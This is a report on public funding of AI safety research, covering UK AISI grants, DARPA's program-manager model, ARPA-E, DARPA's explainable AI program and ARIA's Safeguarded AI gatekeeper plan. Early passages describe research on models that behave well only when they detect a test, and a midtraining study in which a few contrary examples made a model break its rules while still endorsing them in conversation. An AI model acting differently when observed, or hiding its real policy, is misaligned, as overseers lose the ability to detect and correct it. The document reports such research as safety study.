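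Another team, three researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, starts from within AI safety. They are studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass every safety evaluation and still be dangerous in use. The ELLIS Institute says that the grant pays for five people to work on this full time for two years, and that the team will publish its benchmarks, training recipes and code.

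Few results are out yet, since the grants were announced in February. One of the first papers to credit the Alignment Project comes from Arcadia Impact, a London AI safety nonprofit. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that has attracted a lot of interest as a way to make models behave well in situations their developers did not foresee. Developers usually shape a model's behavior late in training by showing it examples, but they can't cover every situation. In alignment midtraining, the model is trained on many documents about the principles it should follow before seeing those examples, in the hope that it will apply the principles where it has seen no examples.

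The researchers invented a setting in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the most profitable crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two models endorsed the charter about equally often, so talking to them would not have revealed the difference.

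A second experiment tested whether a model would follow rules that it had only read about. The late examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the largest model complied 53% of the time after reading the charter documents and 19% without them. Midtraining helped, but not enough to rely on. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not yet show that the method solves the hard part of alignment, though they add that AI companies may use better versions of it. This is useful work, and a firm that sells models has limited reason to publish it. But the paper also credits Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the Alignment Project can't claim all of the result as additional.

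### Smaller grants and larger institutes

AISI had run two smaller programs before. For its Systemic Safety Grants, which concern AI's effects on infrastructure and society, it left most of the reviewing to UKRI. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI picked 20, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each of the 20 received up to £200,000.

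The winning projects are varied. They include a study of AI in judicial decisions, a project on the privacy risks of smart wearables, and work at Oxford on "hard choices", in which a philosopher and a roboticist ask how a machine should decide when neither option is better. A unit of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in hazardous industries. The breadth of the call and the outside reviewers surely contributed to this variety, and some groups may have submitted work they were already planning.

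The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security, including cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. Shortlisted applicants spent about two weeks with a sponsor. In *Grants*, UK AISI told applicants to offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This makes additionality an entry requirement, but every applicant has a reason to claim it and AISI has no easy way to check. AISI would learn more by asking rejected applicants a year later whether they did the work anyway.

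NSF also supports trustworthy AI through its national AI research institutes, which are groups of universities. Each institute typically receives about $20 million over five years, which is what NSF planned to spend on the whole Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Since 2023, the University of Maryland has led the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which tries to give people affected by AI systems a say in how those systems are designed. This subject is some distance from alignment, but the institute format may still suit a young field because five years is long enough to train a doctoral student.

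### Newcomers and incumbents

In its guidance, UK AISI welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" the field and said that solving the problem would need people who might never have considered it. But when asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, it replied that relevant expertise and a record of delivering work in the field were important, and that approval was less likely without them. It would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

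Both messages make sense if AISI was looking for people who were experts in something else. Several winners fit that description. Two statisticians in Canada each received $165,000 for a year, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they are fellows. One of them, Bei Jiang, will use statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events to estimate how often language models fail in ways that ordinary testing misses. She is applying a statistician's methods to a new subject, so switching takes little effort. Other winners were incumbents, including the ELLIS team and LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems. These examples show that AISI funded both groups but are too few to show the proportions, which could be found by sorting all 60 teams by what they had published before July 2025.

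The terms suited students least. A doctoral student could not lead an application without an employment contract at the university, and AISI would pay for a student's work only during the project, not for a full four-year doctorate. NSF's three- and four-year grants come closer to covering a full doctorate. If students are the cheapest people to bring into a new field, the Alignment Project's design favored speed over recruitment. It could enlist an economist within months, but the economist's students would need other funding to stay.

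## Program managers with wide discretion: the DARPA model

A DARPA program manager both helps applicants write proposals and decides which to fund, whereas AISI's sponsors help with proposals but leave the decision to a panel. DARPA's director has to approve each program, but no panel of outside scientists can veto it.

### How a program works

DARPA's program managers usually come from a university or a company, serve three to five years and go back. Jack Ruina, who became the agency's director in 1961, began the tradition of leaving research programs largely to the managers, according to *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010). Because their terms are short, managers can't wait for a field to take an interest in a problem, and they have no long career at the agency to protect. The drawback is that a program can easily lose the person who understood it.

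Each program starts from the thesis that some capability is nearly within reach and that a few years of concentrated funding would achieve it. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, required every proposer to answer the same questions, including what limits current practice, what is new about the idea, how to measure success, and what the "mid-term exams" would be.

The manager then picks the teams. The best argument for trusting one person with this choice is that groups tend to settle on proposals that nobody objects to. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews studies of grant competitions in several countries and concludes that novel proposals are consistently at a disadvantage. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. After the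 panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same scores, against an average success rate of 21.4%.

A program manager who doesn't need anyone's agreement may still be cautious. Between 1990 and 2006, NSF let its own program directors award exploratory grants without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers cite an evaluation that found the grants highly successful in producing transformative science. Yet the directors routinely spent only a small percentage of the money they could have used.

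Milestones give the manager control over a project after the award. One program of the late 2000s tried to send signals inside computer chips with light instead of electricity. Teams had nine months to build and demonstrate the optical components, and only those that succeeded could go on to a two-year phase of designing networks. Teams also had to set their own numerical targets for every six months. The manager required that the components suit commercial chip factories' processes, because he didn't want somebody to get the world's best result by a method no manufacturer could use.

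DARPA often pays rival teams to work on the same problem in different ways. One manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to pay for six teams on a very risky problem because, if four teams all failed, "maybe you left the wrong two out". If each team's approach has a 20% chance of working, and the approaches fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is about 59% with four teams (1 − 0.8⁴) and 74% with six (1 − 0.8⁶).

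Stopping teams early makes this affordable. If a first phase costs $1 million a team and a second costs $10 million, funding all six to the end costs $66 million, while continuing with only the best two costs $26 million. The saving depends on a cheap early test that picks the right two. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that such tests are uncommon in the natural sciences, where many projects need expensive equipment before they can show anything. The 74% is also too optimistic if all six teams share a false assumption.

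### Two dots and a phone call

Fuchs, who studies technology policy, interviewed about 50 people involved in four semiconductor technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. She wanted to know what program managers did day to day, since earlier accounts had concentrated on the agency's structure and culture. She found that the ideas mostly came from researchers, and that the managers contributed by noticing when several people were unknowingly working on the same thing.

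One program manager described how he came to support silicon-germanium, an alloy that can make chips faster. Two researchers had separately shown him that adding germanium changes silicon's electrical properties in a predictable way. One of them, Jason Woo of UCLA, brought a chart with two data points. The manager told him that two data points didn't make a program and asked for a third, which Woo faxed the next day. Woo got a small grant. The manager then called Bernard Meyerson, a senior scientist at IBM. Meyerson said IBM had been looking at the same effect, and the manager gave the company roughly $2 million.

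At that point the manager may have been the only person who knew about all three projects. Leading scientists tend to guard their early results, but DARPA made its grantees present their work to each other at workshops. Meyerson and the other researcher, Eugene Fitzgerald, never published or patented anything together, so a study of co-authorship would have missed the connection. Managers also called smaller meetings. One manager invited a Nobel Prize-winning chemist to a discussion of carbon nanotubes, and the chemist arrived within two days.

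DARPA's choices also influenced people who never received its money. The manager in the silicon-germanium story said the grant gave IBM the validation it needed to spend its own funds. He also said Intel set up a division for one technology after DARPA had told it three or four times that the subject was important. A professor said NSF was more willing to support a researcher's work once DARPA had paid for the early stages and the researcher had published a paper or two. If these accounts are right, a small grant can influence how companies and other agencies spend much larger sums.

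These recollections come from people with a stake in the story, however, and IBM was already studying silicon-germanium when the manager called. Fuchs also chose two of her four technologies, including silicon-germanium, from those that had reached mainstream production. Her study is good evidence of how managers try to steer a field, but not of how often they succeed.

The study does show that managers' habits can survive a change of policy. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, cut the universities' share of DARPA's funding by nearly half, introduced the strict reviews described above, and often required established companies to lead the teams. Managers kept looking for scattered ideas and holding workshops, but the attendees were now often competitors. Some companies found this valuable because a new chip technology needs suppliers and rivals to move in the same direction. A professor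 who had attended a workshop was angry that the companies were "all doing the same thing". Sharing results early helps a field agree on a direction, but this is a benefit only if the direction is right.

### Licklider's office and its students

The model's most famous success is in computing. In 1962, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set up DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office. At the time, most computer users handed over a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the result. Licklider wanted them to work with the machine directly, so he put much of his budget into time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from their own terminals.

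Licklider gave large sums to a few places. MIT received about $2 million for the first year of its Project MAC, and other recipients included Stanford, Berkeley and what is now Carnegie Mellon. The heads of these laboratories were largely free to spend the money as they chose. Licklider left in 1964, but his successors kept the approach and added the University of Utah, where students worked on computer graphics. One of them, John Warnock, later co-founded Adobe, and another, Edwin Catmull, co-founded Pixar. Robert Taylor, who ran the office in the late 1960s, moved to Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto and recruited people he had funded while at DARPA. They built the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and windows on its screen.

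These students are probably the reason the office's influence lasted. Licklider and his successors chose the training they received, and they went on to teach the next generation. The British researchers in Madsen and Nielsen's study could return to their old subjects when their targeted grants ended, but a doctoral student at MIT or Utah in 1968 had no earlier subject to return to. Computer science was so new that the first American department had opened only in 1962.

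It is less clear how much would have happened without them. Fernando Corbató demonstrated time-sharing at MIT in 1961, before Licklider reached DARPA. In Britain, Donald Davies independently worked out packet switching, the internet's method of breaking messages into small blocks. The DARPA office used packet switching to build a network across the United States, while Davies got only enough support for a local one at his own laboratory. This suggests that the money did more for the scale and speed of the work than for the ideas, but it is only one comparison, between countries that differed in many other ways.

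### The billion-dollar plan for machine intelligence

Twenty years later the same office began a far more ambitious project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The aim was to build a machine that could "see, hear, speak, and think like a human", as Roland and Shiman put it in *Strategic Computing* (2002). American politicians were worried about Japan's Fifth Generation computer program, and the Reagan administration was increasing defense spending.

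Robert Kahn, the office's director, planned the program as a pyramid. Better facilities for making chips would lead to faster chips, then to new kinds of computer, then to AI software and finally to machine intelligence. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it went, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the plan to Congress and the armed services, and he wanted products. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the three that DARPA offered: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Clint Kelly, who had earlier funded a robot that did backflips, helped define them. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, the choices reflected both what Kahn's research seemed likely to make possible and what would interest the services.

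Each product depended on several lines of research finishing at about the same time. The vehicle needed software that could interpret camera images, the software needed faster computers, and the computers needed new chips. Somebody had to coordinate this work, but nobody stayed long enough to do it. Kahn and Cooper left within months of each other in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, who had come to turn their ideas into a working plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office, reorganized the work and then spent much of his two years trying to recover money lost in budget cuts. His successor, Jack Schwartz, thought it was conceited to try to orchestrate this kind of research. He cut support for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, even though Cooper's applications relied on them.

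Roland and Shiman's account of the results is mixed:

| Part of the program | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language software | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Battle management | Gave the Navy two useful planning and analysis systems |
| Computers with many processors working in parallel | Worked in practice, but were hard to program |
| Chip-making service for universities | Successful, though it began before the program |
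| General-purpose expert systems | Failed to combine the abilities they needed |
| Computer vision | Produced no method that worked consistently |
| Pilot's associate | DARPA canceled it, but kept some useful components |
| Autonomous land vehicle | DARPA canceled it; related research continued |

Supporters also point to software for planning military transport, which reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without giving calculations. They conclude that DARPA managed the initiative "erratically", and that a funder of basic research does better when it develops a broad range of capabilities and lets others combine them. By the end, the initiative had largely given up on machine intelligence and turned to high-performance computing.

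DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew before the historians finished. An office director had reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files and found better documents in former employees' garages and attics. Their book still covers failed projects more fully than most accounts of the agency.

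It also shows that a detailed plan can guarantee little about what researchers end up using. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving research vehicles continued after the initiative ended, but one of them ran on a laptop unrelated to the program. The planners left out computer networking until the late 1980s, by which time NSF led government support for it. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the book, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in those years with almost no financial support. Bowen makes this comparison with hindsight, and the web relied on networks that DARPA had paid for earlier.

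### What ARPA-E's start-ups achieved

The model can be tested more systematically at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, because the agency began recently and turned many applicants away. Scientists changed topic more under its grants than under NSF's general calls, but that doesn't show whether their work was any better. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 young companies that won awards in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, companies that won grants from another Energy Department office, and clean-technology start-ups in none of these groups.

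The table shows each group's results relative to those other start-ups, after matching on industry, age and whether the company already had patents or venture capital. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios come from converting the study's regression coefficients.

| Group | Patents, 2011–14 | Venture capital, 2011–17 |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E winners | 2.2 | 1.9 (not statistically distinguishable from 1) |
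| Rejected ARPA-E applicants | 0.6 (not distinguishable from 1) | 0.1 |
| Winners of other Energy Department grants | 0.8 (not distinguishable from 1) | 1.8 |

The patent result is the clearer of the two. The winners patented at about twice the expected rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Other Energy Department grantees had no such advantage, so money alone doesn't explain it. ARPA-E's program directors may have helped the companies invent more, been good at spotting inventive companies, or encouraged companies to file for more patents, since the agency advertises its patents.

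The winners did much better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than similar start-ups that had never applied. With only 25 winners, the estimate for venture capital is very uncertain, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1. The winners were no more likely than the comparison companies to survive, be bought or go public.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest that ARPA-E may attract companies with riskier or more expensive plans, and that an award may let them catch up with the rest. If so, the rejected applicants show what would have happened to the winners without the money. But the winners were stronger from the start. Before 2010, 56% of them had raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected companies. The statistics adjust for this, but not for everything a program director might notice in a meeting. The rejected sample also includes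 only applicants whom ARPA-E had encouraged and who agreed to publish a description of their project in a list meant to help them make connections. Companies that already had investors lined up had less reason to join the list, which might exaggerate the gap between winners and rejected applicants.

ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), a Washington think tank's defense of the agency, makes the stronger claim that ARPA-E's companies raise more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. It adds that the agency's first 580 project teams received about $1.5 billion and attracted more than $1.8 billion in private money. That total is weak evidence that ARPA-E brought in new investment, because investors had backed more than half of the 2010 winners before ARPA-E did. In Goldstein and colleagues' data, 52% of the winners raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of other start-ups, but the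 difference was within the margin of error once they accounted for the companies' earlier records.

### Choosing the successes afterwards

People who recommend the DARPA model usually cite the internet, the personal computer or the laser. Critics object that any funder looks brilliant if you list only its best results, and that a fair account would include forgotten programs. DARPA has spent billions of dollars over more than six decades, so some of its projects would have succeeded even if its managers had chosen them at random.

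Corredoira, Goldfarb and Shi (2017), in *Federal Funding and the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoid this problem by looking at ordinary patents as well as famous ones. They matched 4,311 federally funded patents with similar corporate patents and traced later inventions through several generations of citations. The typical federal patent was no more influential than the typical corporate one, but the most influential federal patents had about 51% more influence than their corporate counterparts. Most of the advantage came from university research supported by the Defense Department, NSF and the health department, which includes the NIH. This supports the idea that public money produces rare but very important inventions. It doesn't show that DARPA's methods are responsible, because the study doesn't separate DARPA from the rest of the Defense Department, and NSF and the NIH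 rely mainly on peer review.

The other common objection is that DARPA works because it has a customer. Military officers stationed in its building tell program managers what the services need, and the Pentagon can buy a technology long before it is cheap enough for anyone else. Bonvillian's *The Connected Science Model for Innovation* closely ties the rise of American innovation after 1945 to defense investment, so DARPA may owe part of its record to the much larger budgets around it. ARPA-E has no comparable buyer. A new battery has to compete on price with what utilities and carmakers already use, which could explain why ARPA-E's start-ups patent more without doing better in the market. But a customer isn't always necessary or enough. IBM adopted silicon-germanium for commercial reasons, while DARPA canceled two of Strategic Computing's three military applications.

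Pierre Azoulay, Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney answered both objections in 2019 by narrowing the claim. They consider two parts of the model essential: administrative flexibility, and program directors with real authority over design, selection and management. They argue that the model suits research with a definite mission, where the technology is immature but could improve a lot and good ideas have trouble reaching the people who could develop them. A military buyer can supply the mission, but a government could also supply one in another way. On this account, nobody should expect the model to improve every kind of research, and a list of DARPA's successes is not the right evidence for it. Fuchs had already argued that imitators should copy the way managers work with researchers. In *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she calls this "bottom-up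 governance", to distinguish it from officials choosing winners.

The narrower claim is more believable, though it is hard to apply in advance. In 1983, expert systems looked like the kind of immature technology that was about to improve quickly, but they disappointed nearly everyone. A funder can reduce the damage from such misjudgments by making small first awards and continuing to fund rival approaches, provided its managers are willing to admit that an approach has failed.

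For AI safety, it also matters who would use the results. Public institutes such as AISI are obvious users of evaluation research because they need better tests for the models they examine. A program manager could ask them what they lack, pay several teams to build it and stop funding those whose tests prove unreliable. A new alignment method is useful only if AI companies adopt it, and no program manager can order them to. The silicon-germanium program suggests involving the companies' own researchers early and treating a company's decision to spend its own money as a milestone.

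## Explainable AI and Safeguarded AI: two programs compared

DARPA and ARIA have both used program managers to try to make AI systems more trustworthy. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and kept to its plan. It aimed to help people judge when to rely on a machine. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 and dropped a central part of its plan in 2025. It aimed to prove mathematically that a machine would stay within set limits, which would leave less to human judgment.

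### Eleven ways to explain a machine

Early AI programs worked through explicit logical steps and could print them out. A modern neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns in a very large number of numerical settings, so nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a trade-off between accuracy and clarity. Deep neural networks tend to predict best but are the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, are easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA bet that new methods could offer a better combination. The paper's graph of this trade-off is notional, so the program began more from a common impression among researchers than from a measurement.

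DARPA funded three strategies. Some teams changed neural networks so that their internal parts matched things people recognise. Raytheon BBN linked individual artificial neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, which let its system justify calling an object a bicycle. Others built models with a readable structure from the start. A few teams kept the model as it was and ran experiments on it. Charles River Analytics, for example, added and removed concepts to see how the output changed.

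Eleven teams worked on these methods and on the screens for presenting the explanations. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Gunning (2016) had already made psychology a separate technical area in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his briefing to prospective applicants nine months before the launch.

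DARPA wanted the explanations to help intelligence analysts decide which of a system's alerts to pursue, and to help operators decide which missions to give a drone. The evaluators therefore had the teams run experiments with people under four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with full explanations and with none isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing it with the standard system shows whether the team gave up accuracy to make its model explainable.

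Teams measured whether users liked the explanations, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. A user with appropriate trust accepts the system's advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an analyst may like a fluent explanation of a false alarm and then act on the alarm.

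In the first phase, the teams chose their own test problems, which ranged from spotting pedestrians in photographs to playing StarCraft. This let each team work on something it understood, but it also meant nobody could rank the 11 approaches.

### What the explanations improved

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University describe a series of their experiments in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. The early results were modest. The first experiment used a simple video game in which an AI-controlled tank decides which of four areas to attack. The researchers split 124 people into four groups: one got no explanations, one saw maps highlighting what the AI was paying attention to, one saw bar charts of the rewards it expected from each option, and one saw both. Everyone tried to predict 14 of the AI's decisions, then wrote down how they thought the AI worked.

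Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw none. The bar charts helped people predict decisions more than the maps did, but accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no sign that people improved with practice. This was a very easy test case, a toy game with four options and a two-hour session to study it.

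Dodge and colleagues then suspected that users struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent picture of its own. They built a new agent that plans several moves ahead, and showed 11 students its full tree of possible futures. Another 11 saw an agent that didn't look ahead. The first group made 48 comments that drew on the explanations and reported nine apparent flaws in the AI's reasoning, compared with 20 comments and four flaws from the second group. The numbers are small, and they don't show whether the students were right.

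The clearest improvement came from the after-action review, a routine the US Army devised in the 1970s in which soldiers compare what should have happened with what happened and work out why. Dodge and colleagues adapted it by having users predict the AI's next moves, watch them, and then answer set questions about the result. A control group saw the same explanations without the routine. People who followed the routine found more of the AI's flaws and raised fewer false alarms, and both differences were statistically significant. The gain therefore came from giving people a way to use the explanations.

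The participants were experienced gamers, so the result may not hold for the analysts and drone operators DARPA had in mind. Other teams had more encouraging early findings. Gunning and Aha report that explanations from SRI International's system, which answers questions about images and video, substantially improved users' performance in initial studies. But a later experiment outside the program is a reason for caution. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that, in a trial of software for matching academic papers with reviewers, explanations from popular methods made users more confident. Extra confidence helps only when the system is right, so DARPA was wise to measure satisfaction and appropriate trust separately.

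### How much of the field DARPA created

Research on explaining AI grew a lot around the time of DARPA's XAI program, but DARPA wasn't responsible for all of that growth. The program's three strategies came from work that already looked promising in 2016. One group had published a method for learning readable lists of rules in 2015, and another had just shown how to explain any model by observing how its outputs change with its inputs. Researchers were also holding workshops on the subject at the main AI conferences. Gunning and Aha connect the growth in this research to the spread of opaque models, and that spread would have happened without XAI.

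Counting papers that use the term "explainable AI" would probably exaggerate DARPA's influence further. The agency chose that name over "interpretable" and "transparent", so some of the apparent growth would be older research under a new label.

DARPA can more plausibly take credit for the experiments with users. Machine-learning researchers can usually test a method by running it on a dataset, which is much quicker than recruiting 124 people for two hours each. Gunning and Aha insisted that no automatic score could replace such experiments, and the program's contracts gave 11 teams money and a reason to run them. It seems unlikely that all of these teams would have run them without the program.

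A comparison of each team's papers from before 2017 and after 2021, like Madsen and Nielsen's, would show whether the teams kept testing their methods on people. DARPA could make the same comparison for the teams it turned down.

### Defenses and proofs

Another DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), funded defenses against inputs that an adversary designs to fool a machine-learning system, such as a few stickers that make a car's software misread a stop sign. This kind of robustness is easier to measure than explainability because a tester can attack the system and count its errors without recruiting users.

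CLARA, which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2026, returns to explanations but requires a proof of each answer that a computer can check. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by the program's manager (Grosof, 2026), proposes combining machine learning with automated reasoning, a branch of AI that derives conclusions from explicit rules. Rules make it possible to prove each answer step by step, but the calculations can become too large to carry out. Describing every way in which 600 yes-or-no statements might depend on one another takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it takes only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. Teams have 15 months to combine at least one technique of each kind and nine more to combine three techniques, and their systems must make no more errors than the best existing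 ones. Grosof wants people who aren't logicians to be able to follow the proofs, but none of the metrics in his briefing requires an experiment with users, which looks like a gap given the results from Oregon State.

### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI also relies on proofs, but its original purpose was more ambitious. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the program, became its Programme Director, and published the first version of his thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in February 2024. The idea was to use advanced AI to build a system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular job. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls this system a "gatekeeper".

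Suppose an AI is to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they don't know about it. They then write a specification of what counts as safe. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current thesis, gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the grid, that might be

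*P*(blackout | the AI acts) ≤ *P*(blackout | the AI does nothing) + *ε*

where *ε* is a very small number that the public or a regulator has accepted. The AI then has to produce a controller for the grid together with a proof that the controller meets this specification in the model. A simple program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand how the AI thinks or trust its intentions.

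*Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an enthusiastic post on the Alignment Forum, described today's models as too flawed to be safe and this approach as the most credible alternative to scaling them up. Dalrymple also hoped that a convincing demonstration might persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers. According to The Next Web (2024), ARIA intended to have a proof of concept in one field, such as grid balancing or supply chains, by the end of the program.

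ARIA divided the work into three parts, two of which it has since changed substantially:

| Part | Original plan | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for describing systems and checking proofs | Broader in scope, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit to adapt AI models to the task | Canceled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecoms | Proofs about security software |

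### Canceling the machine-learning phase

The machine-learning work would have taken £18 million, almost a third of the budget. ARIA (2025) first offered to pay up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. It then opened the contest for the full £18 million to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview that ARIA published in late November, describes how the agency decided to stop the application process for the nonprofit shortly before it closed. Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would probably end up choosing nobody, and its chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could. He agreed quickly, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him. Dalrymple's reason was that each of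 the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon build most of what the nonprofit was supposed to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for it.

Funders rarely test their own programs for additionality midway through. The forecast has held up well so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for its next round of projects, cites a test in which general-purpose models had to write programs and prove them correct. Without an £18 million grant from ARIA, the models succeeded 82%, 44% and 27% of the time in the three proof languages tested.

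The direct cost of stopping was small. ARIA had paid five teams of one or two people for three and a half months, at most three years of one person's time in total. Applicants without that funding lost their own time. However, ARIA had wanted the nonprofit to have unusually strict security, and expected it to have a diverse board whose main task would be to ensure good decisions about releasing its models. AI companies may well develop the same capabilities by default, but there is less reason to expect them to set up that kind of organisation.

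ARIA had recruited 22 theory projects, many in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. The mathematician John Baez, who followed the program from outside, wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that all but a few of the teams had since been cut off from the main project and could now do whatever they wanted. He apologised in advance for any errors, and ARIA's list of projects still shows many of the teams as active. If he is right, the teams have lost their common goal but apparently not their funding, so their next papers will be a good test of persistence.

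Nine teams had also begun work on applications. One of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where a gatekeeper would be useful. ARIA let these projects finish but canceled the larger second phase they had been preparing for. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had assumed that developers might keep the riskiest models from the public, but it concluded that they had not.

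Dalrymple then became the program's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before it began, took over as Programme Director. This handover was much less disruptive than those in DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, where new managers discarded their predecessors' plans. Ammann had taken part in the conversation that led to the cancellation, and her May 2026 thesis continues the change of direction that Dalrymple started.

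### Proofs about software

The program now concentrates on formal verification of software, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. For example, a program might copy incoming messages into a space that holds 256 characters. A tester might try messages of 10, 100 and 256 characters and find no problem. But if an attacker sends 300, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to the space, which may let the attacker take control of the machine. Formal verification would instead require a proof that the program never writes past position 256, whatever message it receives.

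Such a proof is hard to find, but a small program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. An engineer can therefore use a proof from an AI system without trusting the system.

DARPA showed that this could work outside the laboratory. Between 2012 and 2017, its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) built verified flight-control software for vehicles that included a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall, citing HACMS as the precedent, while she was waiting to start the job, so the idea did not come to ARIA through her alone, if at all.

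HACMS was a successful demonstration, but most of the software industry did not change its practices. Ammann admits that formal methods are still a specialist's tool, and the main reason is cost. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI has now made the proofs cheap.

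ARIA's call in May 2026 offered £20 million for teams to build security software with proofs, about £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. ARIA planned to choose three to six teams and now lists eight projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies something for six weeks, an independent group of attackers tries to break it for one week, and in the last week the team reviews the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over the roughly eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027, that could use up about half of a grant.

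The attackers are there because a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may be incomplete. For example, engineers might prove that a firewall never lets an unapproved message through but forget to specify who may change the list of approved senders. Proofs about code also can't stop an employee from giving away a password. ARIA estimates that attacks on the software alone account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

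### What the narrower goal leaves out

The new program is easier to carry out than the old one, mainly because software is easier to describe than the world. A piece of code has a bounded range of possible behavior, which engineers can in principle specify in full. A model of an electricity grid has to include weather, failing equipment and the people who use the grid, and a proof about the model is of little use if the model is wrong. Neural network controllers add another difficulty, since a complete proof of their behavior may be infeasible.

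Ammann's thesis describes one way around this. Engineers look for a quantity that is lowest when the system is in its safe state and that falls with every step the system takes:

*V*(next state) < *V*(current state)

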